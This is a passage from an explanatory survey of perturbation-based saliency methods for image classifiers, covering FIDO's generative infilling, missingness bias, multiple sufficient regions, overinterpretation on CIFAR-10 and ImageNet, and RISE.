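| Generated content | whatever the surroundings suggest | new textures or objects | 8.9 |
| Noise | the outline of the hole | edges and strong fine texture | 4.4 |
| Pixels from another photograph | the outline of the hole | edges and perhaps another object | not tested |

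Noise has the lowest figure, but it isn't necessarily the best filler, because the test can't distinguish between removing the bird and adding a pattern that overwhelms everything else. We also don't know what figure a perfect removal would give, since the water or branches around a bird are evidence too.

Pixels from another photograph have natural colours and textures, but they may also include a recognisable object, such as a dog. Averaging over many replacement photographs reduces the effect of any one of them but requires running the classifier more times.

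When Agarwal blurred 2,000 entire photographs as strongly as Fong and Vedaldi did, the classifier still gave the target class an average probability of 0.32. This is a problem for the 2017 searches, because a preservation game that uses this blur as filler starts at about 0.32, on average, before it keeps any pixels.

### How FIDO fills the gaps

Chang and colleagues wanted to know how the classifier would respond if it had not seen part of the image. Their answer is an average over everything that could plausibly have been there:

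$$p(c \mid x_{\text{keep}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim p(\hat{x} \mid x_{\text{keep}})}\big[\, p(c \mid x_{\text{keep}}, \hat{x}) \,\big]$$

Here x̂ is one possible fill for the hole. Nobody knows the true distribution of fills, so a generative model trained on photographs supplies them. The strongest model tested was Contextual Attention, a network that fills a hole with texture consistent with its surroundings.

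A generator requires a mask that marks each pixel as either missing or present, but the 2017 masks contain values such as 0.4. Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, therefore searches over probabilities. It gives each pixel u a keep-probability θ_u and draws masks z of zeros and ones from these probabilities.

1. Set every keep-probability to 0.5, on a grid of 56 by 56 cells that is then enlarged to the size of the image.
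2. Draw a batch of masks, deciding independently for each pixel whether to keep it.
3. For each mask, have the generator fill the removed pixels, given the kept ones.
4. Run the classifier on the filled images and compute the objective.
5. Adjust the keep-probabilities by gradient descent, and repeat from step 2 for 300 batches.

This takes about a minute per image. The final keep-probabilities are the saliency map.

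Step 5 needs a derivative, but a yes-or-no draw doesn't have a useful one. FIDO replaces each draw with a smooth approximation, the Concrete distribution:

$$z_u = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{\theta_u}{1-\theta_u} + \log\frac{\varepsilon_u}{1-\varepsilon_u}\right]\right)$$

where ε_u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ squeezes its input into the same range, and the temperature t is 0.1. If θ_u is 0.7 and ε_u happens to be 0.4, the bracket is 0.44 and z_u is 0.988, which is almost a clear "keep". At a temperature of 1 it would be 0.61. A low temperature thus gives nearly binary masks that still change smoothly with θ_u, although the resulting gradients are slightly biased.

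With s_c for the log-odds of class c and φ(x, z) for the filled image, the search for a sufficient region minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \theta}\big[-s_c(\phi(x, z)) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\big]$$

and the search for a destroying region minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \theta}\big[\,s_c(\phi(x, z)) + \lambda \lVert 1 - z \rVert_1\big]$$

The paper defines z = 0 as a removed pixel but prints the two size penalties with their signs reversed. With the printed signs, the penalty in the first search would increase with every pixel removed, so the search could keep the whole image. The published regions are small, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

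### Better crops and worse boxes

In 2018, Chang and colleagues tested FIDO on a ResNet classifier with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They searched for sufficient regions using six ways of filling in the removed pixels. Lower scores are better on both measures. One of these, the saliency metric, is low when a small crop is enough for the classifier to still give the class a high probability.

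| Filler | Localisation error (%) | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1 | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6 | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8 | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7 | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2 | 0.433 |
| Contextual Attention | 57.0 | −0.021 |

The strongest generator has the best saliency metric but the worst localisation error, which is possible because a box can fail the localisation test by being too small or too large. Suppose the object's box covers 40% of the image. A box inside it that covers 15% of the image fails because their overlap, 0.15/0.40, is below one half. But if the classifier gives that crop a probability of 0.9, its saliency metric is an excellent −1.79. A box around the entire image also fails, with an overlap of 0.40, but its saliency metric is poor.

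Mean colour probably produced many boxes that were too large, since both its results are fairly close to those for the whole image (59.7% and 1.029). Contextual Attention left the smallest share of the map outside the human-drawn boxes, which suggests that its boxes were often too small. Chang and colleagues don't report box sizes, so this is an inference.

The fixed cut-off of 0.5 for turning the map into a box also hurt the localisation result. Agarwal reran FIDO with a tuned cut-off on 2,000 correctly classified images and got an error of 27.9%. These images were easier, but FIDO's lead over the whole-image box also grew, from less than 3 points in the original test to more than 10.

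The generator accounts for only part of the improvement in the saliency metric, on which lower is better. On a subset of 1,000 images, the 2017 search with a blur scored 1.097, FIDO with the same blur scored 0.763, and FIDO with the Contextual Attention generator scored −0.092. Sampling binary masks therefore helped on its own, and the generator helped more. Adding the generator to the 2017 search worked badly because the soft mask had to be made binary, and the score ranged from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on the cut-off.

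### Which search produces more artefacts?

Chang and colleagues saw more artefacts in the masks for destroying regions than in those for sufficient regions, especially when they filled the removed pixels with the mean colour. They suggest that destroying a prediction is too easy, because an edit can lower the probability of "goose" by raising the probability of any of the other 999 classes. Adversarial attacks exploit the same freedom. A search for a sufficient region has to raise the probability of one particular class, which is harder to do by accident. Chang and colleagues used only sufficient regions in their remaining experiments.

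Agarwal recommends the opposite choice because the generator, Contextual Attention, learned to fill holes from their surroundings. It does the same task when a search for a destroying region removes the main object. In a search for a sufficient region, it must instead fill in the whole background around the part of the object that is kept. Agarwal tried both tasks on 50 photographs of birds. The pictures looked realistic when the bird was removed, but when the bird was kept, the generator added feathers and beaks to the background.

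These two arguments are compatible. Sufficient regions are harder to fake, but they also require the generator to fill in most of the picture. The pasted beaks could make a region look sufficient when it isn't, but they can't directly explain FIDO's good score on the saliency metric, because that test uses a crop of the original photograph with no generated pixels.

### Does an edited image tell us anything about normal behaviour?

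Every method that removes pixels faces a more general objection. A classifier's training on ordinary photographs doesn't determine how it should respond to one that is half black. Its output on such an image may therefore tell us little about how it classifies ordinary ones.

Agarwal describes a photograph of a freight car that the classifier recognised with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391. Greying out pieces of the background lowered it to 0.003, even though the car was still there. It seems implausible that the background was better evidence for a freight car than the car itself.

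The errors also fall disproportionately into a few classes. Agarwal examined 100,000 images made by greying out random segments of 200 photographs. The classifier assigned about 20.5% of them to three classes, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and a mushroom called "hen-of-the-wood". If it had spread its predictions evenly over the 1,000 classes, these three would have received 0.3%.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this effect missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 soon changed its prediction, even when they removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original class. The model classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were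 missing.

The choice of filler matters a great deal for smallest sufficient regions, because the search tests images that are almost entirely filler. If black squares push the classifier towards "crossword puzzle", the search must keep extra pixels to counteract them, and the region comes out too large. The same push makes a destroying region too small. Bassan and colleagues add that stepwise searches can make the problem worse, since each step relies on the classifier's response to another unnatural image.

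An edited image is still a valid input, so the classifier's response to it is a fact about the classifier. Fong and Vedaldi accept that artefacts reveal something about a network, but they wanted to describe how it behaves under normal conditions. Most people who ask why a photograph was classified as a seal want the same.

### Realistic filling can restore the evidence

A realistic filler keeps the edited image closer to the classifier's training images, but it may also restore what the mask removed. Suppose a mask keeps a seal's whiskers and hides the rest of the image. The generator produces a seal in 60% of its draws, and the classifier gives those images a seal score of 0.95. In the other 40% it produces a rock, and the score is 0.10. The average, 0.61, is a reasonable estimate of how the classifier would respond to a photograph containing those whiskers. But it overstates the evidence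 the whiskers provide on their own, because the generator supplied most of the seal in the high-scoring images.

Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 images and found that the correct class kept a much higher probability when the pixels were filled in by the two learned generators than by mean colour, blur or random colours. They count this as a success because random removal shouldn't destroy the object, but the result is ambiguous, since a generator that repaired the object would produce it too.

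*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) shows such a repair. Lindl and colleagues used LaMa, a newer network for filling holes, with LIME. LIME ranks image segments by removing random sets of them and fitting a linear model to the results. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips but left thin traces of them along its border, and LaMa used these traces to paint the rose hips back in. When Lindl and colleagues widened the mask by a few pixels, LaMa painted background instead.

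They also compared how close the edited images were to real photographs, using a distance based on a classifier's internal features. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 when each segment was filled with its own mean colour, and 56.5 for DeepFill, an older generator from the same family as Contextual Attention. DeepFill's images were therefore further from real photographs than those filled with flat colour. LaMa's low distance is harder to interpret, because a generator that restored every removed pixel perfectly would get a distance of 0, but its edited images would be identical to the originals.

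The benefit for the explanations was modest. The table gives averages over 100 images. Agreement, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how similar the rankings from repeated runs are. For both generators, it comes from runs with masks widened by 5 pixels.

| Filler | Saliency metric, mask not widened | Saliency metric, widened by 3 pixels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment's mean colour | −1.625 | – | 0.889 |
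| DeepFill | −1.637 | −1.699 | 0.723 |
| LaMa | −1.766 | −1.816 | 0.852 |

These scores look much better than FIDO's because Lindl and colleagues chose the best of 20 cut-offs for each image, so the two sets aren't comparable. LaMa scored slightly better than flat colour but gave less stable rankings and took almost three times as long, about 12 seconds per image. Agarwal, by contrast, had found that DeepFill made LIME more consistent. But that test compared DeepFill with plain grey, used a different classifier and drew fewer samples per explanation, any of which might explain the difference.

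Diffusion models produce even more realistic pictures. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses one, Stable Diffusion, to test rankings. It removes the highest-ranked patches and prompts the model to fill the hole with the classifier's second-choice class. The ranking passes if the prediction changes to that class. Naming a different class stops the model from restoring the first one, but it also deliberately adds evidence for the new class, so the test measures the effect of replacing the patches rather than removing them.

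A good test should separate real rankings from random ones. On VGG, a convolutional network, the average gap between the two was 0.55 when Stable Diffusion filled in the removed pixels, 0.42 with blur, 0.18 with deleted pixels and 0.10 with mean colour. On a vision transformer, Stable Diffusion did about as well as blur and mean colour, which suggests that transformers are less sensitive to crude fillers.

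Cohen and colleagues never fill more than half of the image, because beyond that point Stable Diffusion often adds a second object. A smallest sufficient region may cover only a tenth of the photograph, so testing it would mean generating the other nine tenths. Their results therefore give little support for using diffusion models to search for such regions.

Medicine has a neater way to prevent restoration. *IBO* (2024) fills cancerous regions of tissue images with a diffusion model trained only on tissue without cancer, so the model has no examples of cancer to reproduce. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists other medical studies that replace tumours or lesions with healthy tissue. This works when we know in advance what evidence the filler must not contain. ImageNet would need a separate generator for each of its 1,000 classes,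 and even then a generator trained without images of seals might restore the ice that the classifier also relies on.

### Changing the classifier instead of the filler

If the problem is that the classifier has never seen missing pixels, it can be trained on images that have them. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on images with a random half of their patches blacked out. The retrained network kept its predictions through the removal of many more patches, and tests could again distinguish explanations of those predictions from random ones.

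Retraining has the same drawback as the self-explaining network: it explains a different classifier from the original. Bassan and colleagues also warn that hiding random parts of the image during training can hide the features that matter and make the classifier less accurate. Retraining makes most sense before a classifier goes into use, when its developers can still choose to deploy the version they explain.

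*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) proposes a correction that needs less computation. In its main example, a vision transformer correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but blacking out irrelevant patches changes the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. The paper's method, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and replaces its raw class scores z with Wz + b. It learns W and b (six numbers in total when there are two classes) from pairs of whole and edited images, so that the corrected prediction for the edited image matches the original prediction for the whole one.

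They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on edited and on whole images. If it predicts "tumour" for half of the whole scans but only a tenth of the edited ones, the bias is 0.37. By this measure, MCal often did better than retraining the network. But the measure depends only on the overall frequencies, so in this example a classifier that labelled each edited scan by tossing a coin would get a perfect 0.

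MCal's training target is also questionable for finding sufficient regions, because it counts a changed prediction as an error even when the removed patches contained the tumour. The correction could therefore make some regions look sufficient even though they lack the evidence. It is better suited to correcting a general bias towards "healthy" than to deciding whether a particular region is sufficient.

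Vision transformers can avoid fillers altogether. Each image patch carries a label for its position, so a transformer can run on only some of the patches. Jain and colleagues left patches out of the computation, and the transformer kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were gone. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Retraining the transformer with missing patches made little difference, which is good evidence that it already handled them well. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more photographs that transformers classify correctly with patches left out, while a ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked versions.

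For a vision transformer, leaving patches out seems the best choice, since the resulting region doesn't depend on an arbitrary colour or a second network. It isn't perfectly neutral, because the positions of the remaining patches still form a shape. The regions are also coarse. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a standard photograph has only 196 of them, so a region can't include a pair of whiskers without including everything else in the same patch. Convolutional networks can't use this method because they need a complete image. For them, it is sensible to repeat the search with fillers that fail in different ways, such as a blur and a generator, and to be suspicious of any region that is sufficient with only one of them.

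## Does an image have one smallest region, and would a person recognise it?

A single highlighted region is often not the classifier's only evidence, and it often doesn't make sense to people. People who see only one region tend to assume otherwise on both points.

### Counting the regions

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for several sufficient regions in each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. A set of patches counted as sufficient if a VGG network's confidence on the set was at least 90% of its confidence on the whole image. The sets were also supposed to have no smaller part that passed the same test.

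They used beam search, which builds up several candidate sets at once. In its widest version it runs as follows.

1. Take the 15 patches that score highest on a heatmap of the image, each as a candidate set.
2. Extend each candidate by one patch, trying the 15 highest-scoring patches that it doesn't yet contain.
3. Run the classifier on the extended sets and keep the best 15.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sets are sufficient.

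The number of candidates can change which region a search finds. In the three-patch example, a sufficient set needs 90% of 0.98, or 0.88. A search with one candidate might start with A, add B to reach 0.65, and end up with the whole image. A search with three candidates also tries B with C, which reaches 0.95, and stops there.

About 80% of the images had a sufficient region of at most 10 patches (a fifth of the image). Two existing heatmap methods found regions that small for only about half of the images.

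Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 regions per image if the regions may not share any patches, and 4.51 if any two may share one patch. Their breakdown by image gives a different impression.

| Regions found | Images, no shared patch (%) | Images, one shared patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 59 |
| 2 | 15 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 |

These percentages and the averages almost certainly do not describe the same images. Alongside the averages, the paper gives two and three as the most common numbers of regions, but in the breakdown the most common number is one in both columns. The breakdown is probably more reliable. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later review by the same group, reports that about 30% of images have more than one region when regions may share a patch.

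The search may miss some regions because it starts from patches that a heatmap already ranks highly. But if regions are allowed to overlap, five of them could all contain the same patch, and removing it would leave none of them sufficient, so regions are backups for each other only if they share no patches.

### Why backups make one region small and the other large

While developing an earlier heatmap method, the Oregon State group noticed that in some photographs a small patch was enough for a confident prediction, but removing it hardly lowered the confidence. In a photograph of a school bus, for example, the rest of the bus was also enough. Trędowicz and colleagues show the same effect in photographs of several similar objects, such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors. Their search for sufficient pixels kept only one or a few of the objects, whereas a gradient-based heatmap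 highlighted all of them.

Suppose an image of 49 patches has five sufficient regions that don't overlap. The smallest then has at most nine patches. If the classifier is monotonic, a destroying region must include at least one patch from each of the five, so it has at least five patches. More backups reduce the maximum size of the smallest sufficient region and increase the minimum size of a destroying region.

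The size of the destroying region also depends on how much losing one patch lowers the network's confidence. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, measured this for 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet images. They found sufficient regions by beam search, then deleted patches from each region one at a time and counted the smaller sets that kept at least half of the original confidence.

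| Network | Regions per image | Patches per region | Smaller sets that keep half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, taught by a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

The region counts are higher than in the 2020 paper, probably because these regions are allowed to overlap freely. Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if it has many small regions that each fail quickly when they lose a patch, and compositional if its confidence declines gradually as patches are removed. Most of the convolutional networks were disjunctive, and most of the transformers were compositional. In a compositional network, removing one patch from each region may not end the prediction, so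 the destroying region has to be larger than calculated above.

The last column exaggerates the difference. It gives ConvNeXt-T about 520 smaller sets per region, but a region of six patches has only 62 non-empty smaller sets. Either a few images with very large regions raise the average, or the count includes the same set several times. The pattern still seems real, because Jiang and colleagues could change it by retraining variants of ConvNeXt and Swin with batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, which are two ways of rescaling a network's internal signals. The number of smaller sets fell by about 78% in both.

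### Do several regions help people predict the classifier?

Shitole and colleagues display their regions in a structured attention graph. The top level shows up to three sufficient regions that overlap as little as possible. The next level shows the sets of patches left after removing one patch from each region, with the classifier's confidence for each set. Lower levels show the sets left after removing more patches, one at a time, until the confidence falls below 40%.

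They tested the graphs on 60 engineering students in three groups. One group saw the graphs, one saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, and one saw heatmaps from I-GOS, a method related to Fong and Vedaldi's search. Each student answered ten questions about ten photographs. Each question showed two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and the student had to choose the copy that the classifier would assign to the original class with more confidence. Students answered each question first without an explanation and then with one.

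Students got 8.6 out of 10 right on average with the graphs, 5.4 with I-GOS heatmaps and 5.3 with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Guessing would give 5. Students with graphs were also less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while those with heatmaps were about equally confident in both.

The questions suited the graphs, which show the classifier's confidence for partly covered images. Heatmaps don't show this confidence. According to the 2021 review, the task also focused on images with several regions.

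Another 40 students tested two reduced versions of the graph. One showed only the sufficient regions, without the smaller sets below them, which makes it the fairest test of whether just knowing that there are several regions helps. Students scored significantly lower with it than with the full graph, but the paper gives no statistical comparison between it and the heatmaps. The other version lacked a feature that highlighted the parts of the graph most relevant to each answer. According to the review, this feature raised accuracy from 66% to 86%. Even with this feature, students took 70% longer than with heatmaps. Much of the graph's benefit may therefore come from seeing how the confidence falls and from help finding the right place in the graph.

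### Confident predictions from 25 pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) address the assumption that a sufficient region makes sense to people. They say a classifier overinterprets an image when it makes a confident prediction from pixels that look meaningless to people.

They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and ran the stepwise search for sufficient input subsets, which removes one pixel at a time. For images that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, an average of about 25 pixels was enough to keep the confidence that high.

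Carter and colleagues next kept only 5% of the pixels, or 51, in every test image. ResNet18 classified 94.8% of these images correctly, compared with 95.2% of whole images, and its confidence was slightly higher. With 51 random pixels its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. The search chooses pixels that preserve the prediction, so high accuracy was expected, but it is surprising that so few pixels were enough. Overconfidence explains only a little of why so few were needed. After Carter and colleagues corrected ResNet18's probabilities to match its actual accuracy, the average sufficient set grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image.

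Four people then tried to classify 100 of the images with different shares of the pixels visible.

| Pixels visible (%) | Human accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19.2 |
| 30 | 40.0 |
| 50 | 68.2 |
| 100 (from an earlier test) | about 94 |

People clearly can't use the 51 pixels the way the networks do. But even with half of the pixels visible, they failed on almost a third of the images, so part of the difficulty is that people are bad at reading scattered dots. Showing them randomly chosen pixels as well would have helped to separate this difficulty from a lack of meaning in the pixels the networks use.

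### Border pixels on ImageNet

An ImageNet photograph has too many pixels for the stepwise search, so Carter and colleagues removed 100 pixels at a time, using gradients to choose them. For Inception v3, a convolutional network, an average of 9.1% of the pixels was enough for 90% confidence. In a sample of 1,000 photographs, these pixels were concentrated along the borders. For a pizza they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

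The search method may partly explain why the pixels lie near the borders. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version also tended to select pixels near the edges, while the original search mostly found pixels elsewhere for the same ResNet18. For ResNet20, the original search's pixels gathered along the bottom edge because of the way the program broke ties, and breaking ties at random moved them towards the centre. Carter and colleagues correctly reply that every set is sufficient, whichever search finds it, but a map of where the pixels lie still depends on which of the many sufficient sets the search tends to find, as well as on the classifier.

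### Do the pixels contain a real pattern?

The kept pixels have their original values, unlike those of an adversarial image, so Carter and colleagues argue that overinterpretation is a different problem. They also found meaningless sufficient sets in a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. However, there are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so a search could easily find a combination that works by accident.

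Their main answer to this worry was to train new networks from scratch on the chosen pixels alone. They reasoned that if the pixels worked only through a quirk of the first network, a new network would learn nothing from them that helped on test images. The new networks did almost as well as networks trained on whole images.

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on whole images (%) | New ResNet20 (%) | New ResNet18 (%) | New VGG16 (%) |
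|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain valid patterns from the dataset. But the accuracy in the table depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels and hardly on which one learned from them. ResNet20 reaches 92.5% when it trains on whole photographs and 94.9% with 51 pixels chosen by ResNet18. Part of a photograph is unlikely to be better evidence of what it shows than the whole photograph. A more likely explanation is that the chosen pixels reveal ResNet18's prediction, which is right about 95% of the time. The search used that prediction to choose pixels in the test images too, so the choice of pixels could encode the prediction, as it can with masking networks.

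Randomly chosen pixels can't reveal a prediction, so they make a better test. Networks trained on 51 random pixels per image reached 50% to 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five times the accuracy of guessing. Carter and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ImageNet with Inception v3, checking whether the correct class was among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

| Pixels used for training and testing | Correct class ranked first (%) | Correct class among top five (%) |
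|---|---|---|
| All | 77.2 | 93.5 |
| 10%, chosen by the search | 71.4 | 83.7 |
| 10%, random | 64.5 | 85.4 |

The random pixels come close to the chosen ones and beat them on the top-five measure, so sparse pixels contain a lot of information about the class. That information may still be meaningful to people, because 10% of an ImageNet photograph is almost 9,000 pixels and the human test covered only CIFAR-10.

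Carter and colleagues also tested other networks, without retraining them, on the pixels chosen for one ResNet18. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the images correctly, compared with 29.2% for ResNet20 and 27.5% for VGG16. These figures are well above the 10% for random pixels, so the networks use some of the same evidence, but most of what made the pixels sufficient was specific to the first ResNet18.

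### Ensembles and input dropout

Averaging the outputs of several networks was one of two changes that made the sufficient sets larger. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks classified 96.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a single network. Carter and colleagues count the larger sets as an improvement because people recognised more images when more pixels were visible. But the networks in an ensemble respond to different pixels, so the ensemble's sufficient sets would grow even if each network's evidence were as meaningless as before.

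The other change was input dropout, which blanks a random fifth of the pixels during both training and use. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary test images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with added noise, blur and other damage. This improvement is more convincing than a change in size because it shows the network became more reliable on unfamiliar images. The human test used only the original networks, so it is unknown whether people would find this network's sufficient sets any more meaningful.

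### Newer networks

Kelly and colleagues (2025) compared 15 ImageNet classifiers by looking for the smallest set of pixels that reproduces the top class. This set averaged 5.4% of the image for EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, and 23.9% for the older Inception V3. They suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, or that some networks may be less affected by blank pixels. The second explanation seems more likely, because an unsuitable filler can make a region too large, and EVA Giant was also much more accurate than Inception V3.

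Different networks also relied on different places. Kelly and colleagues compared the best network from each of five families, using a measure of overlap that is 0 for sets with no pixels in common and 1 for identical sets. The average overlap ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Differences in set size explain some of the low overlap, but EVA Giant and a ConvNeXt network had sets of similar size and an overlap of only 0.29. Networks can also rely on similar regions and make different predictions. In a photograph labelled "home theater", EVA Giant and a large ConvNeXt network relied on very similar pixels, but ConvNeXt predicted "television".

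The evidence conflicts on whether the size of a region can warn of a likely mistake. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found that the sets for misclassified images were slightly larger, by 2.6% of the image. The two papers used different datasets and search methods, and only Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence.

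Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) checked whether differences between networks might be noise in the search by comparing masks for ViT-S (a small transformer) and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Masks from different random seeds had a correlation of 0.84 within each network, but masks from the two networks had a correlation of only 0.27. This was no higher than the correlation of 0.28 between masks from a trained network and masks from one with random weights. A measure of overlapping area did separate the two cases, at 0.13 for the two trained networks and 0.04 for the trained and untrained pair.

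Their masks look far more sensible than the scattered pixels from CIFAR-10, and usually cover a recognisable part of the object. The search randomly crops, rotates and recolours the image at every step, which is a stronger version of Fong and Vedaldi's random shifts. So how meaningless a sufficient region looks depends partly on the search method.

A recognisable mask can still be misleading about how much of the image the network needs, because the network can also use the blurred surroundings. For ViT-S, masks that kept less than 2% of the image preserved an average probability of 0.93 when the rest was blurred, but only 0.68 when it was grey. In a photograph of a spaniel, replacing the blur with grey lowered the probability from 0.93 to 0.34.

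### Dataset pattern or product of the search?

A region that looks meaningless may accurately reflect a classifier that relies on odd patterns in its training data. It may also be one of countless combinations of pixels that happen to be enough for the classification, found because the search was for the smallest. Running a different search is an easy first check, and the border pixels do badly on it.

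Trying the region on other networks is more informative, since networks trained on the same photographs could all have learned a pattern that recurs in those photographs. The CIFAR-10 pixels mostly don't work on other networks, but coarser regions do better. Jiang and colleagues made heatmaps of 28 by 28 cells with one network, restored the highlighted parts of a blurred image in order, and measured another network's confidence. On a scale from 0 for the fully blurred image to 1 for the whole image, confidence averaged around 0.8 among the newer networks. The scattered pixels therefore look mostly like a product of the search, while the bamboo around the panda could well be a pattern in the dataset, like the spoon that GoogLeNet associated with chocolate sauce.

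The best evidence comes from changing the data. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a network that learned to detect COVID-19 from more than 10,000 chest X-rays. Its heatmaps sometimes highlighted printed characters in the corner of the image. The researchers blurred everything except the character, and the network still predicted COVID-19. They then removed the characters from the dataset, and networks trained on the cleaned images did significantly better on new images. Testing the classifier on photographs of pandas without bamboo could similarly settle the panda case.

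## How are all features ranked by importance?

A smallest sufficient region doesn't rank the pixels inside it or the pixels outside it. In the three-patch example, the region at a threshold of 0.9 is B and C. We can't tell from the region alone whether patch A is worthless or nearly as useful as the other two.

An importance ranking scores every feature, including those outside any smallest sufficient region, and sorts the features by score. A feature can be a pixel, a patch or, in non-image data, a measurement such as blood pressure. Some methods produce scores that add up to a known total, so each score is also the feature's share of that total, or its relative importance. Methods differ in how much of the image they keep when measuring a feature's effect, and this can change which feature ranks first.

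### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest score for a feature is the drop in predicted probability when that feature alone is removed. Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square works this way. In the three-patch example, the score is 0.03 for A and 0.33 each for B and C. Scoring every feature takes one run of the classifier per feature, plus one for the whole image.

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed a more careful version in 2008. They treat the removed feature as unknown and average the prediction over the values it might have had. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted this to images. With p for the original probability and p₋ᵢ for the average probability when feature i is unknown, the score is the drop in log-odds, here with logarithms to base 2:

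$$WE_i = \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2 \frac{p_{-i}}{1-p_{-i}}$$

A negative score means the feature is evidence against the class, which a sufficient region can't show. In a photograph that GoogLeNet correctly classified as a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the prediction and parts of its body were evidence against it. Zintgraf and colleagues think those parts were evidence for "white wolf", the class GoogLeNet ranked second.

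One of their two main changes for images was to remove windows of 10 by 10 pixels instead of single pixels, because they expected a network to cope easily with the loss of one pixel. The windows overlap, and each pixel's score is the average over all the windows that contain it. To their surprise, removing single pixels also had a measurable effect, but the resulting mixture of positive and negative scores was hard to interpret. As the windows grew, the maps became smoother and eventually blurry.

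Second, Zintgraf and colleagues draw replacement values that fit the pixels just around the window, whereas the 2008 method draws them without regard to the rest of the image. A pixel then scores highly only if it matters for the class and its value is hard to predict from its neighbours. In a photograph of a saxophone, the older sampling gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their surroundings.

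Sampling this carefully takes a lot of computation. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 46,225 such windows, and ten samples for each means about 460,000 runs of the classifier. In 2017, one image took an average of 20 minutes with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG.

Like the sliding square, the method removes only one window at a time, so it can miss evidence that appears twice. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) wrote in an earlier version of the work, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, that removing every possible combination of pixels would be ideal but is infeasible.

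### Averaging over random masks

A cheaper way to cover different combinations is to sample them. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score a pixel by the average predicted probability over random masks that keep it:

$$S(u) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[f_c(x \odot m) \mid m(u) = 1\big]$$

The method works as follows.

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keep each cell with probability one half.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random number of pixels.
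3. Multiply the image by the mask, which turns the removed parts black, and record the classifier's probability for the class.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, then average the masks, weighting each by its recorded probability. Divide by the average mask value.

RISE needs no derivatives, so it works on a classifier that returns only its outputs. It also gives a separate map for each class. In a photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest this happened because the training data contained few black sheep.

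In the three-patch example, four combinations contain A, and their average probability is (0.60 + 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.98) / 4 = 0.72. The averages for B and C are both 0.67, so RISE ranks A first. These scores aren't shares of a total, so a fourth patch with no effect would score 0.51, the average over all eight combinations, instead of 0. The brightness of an area in a RISE map therefore shows its importance only relative to the rest of the map.

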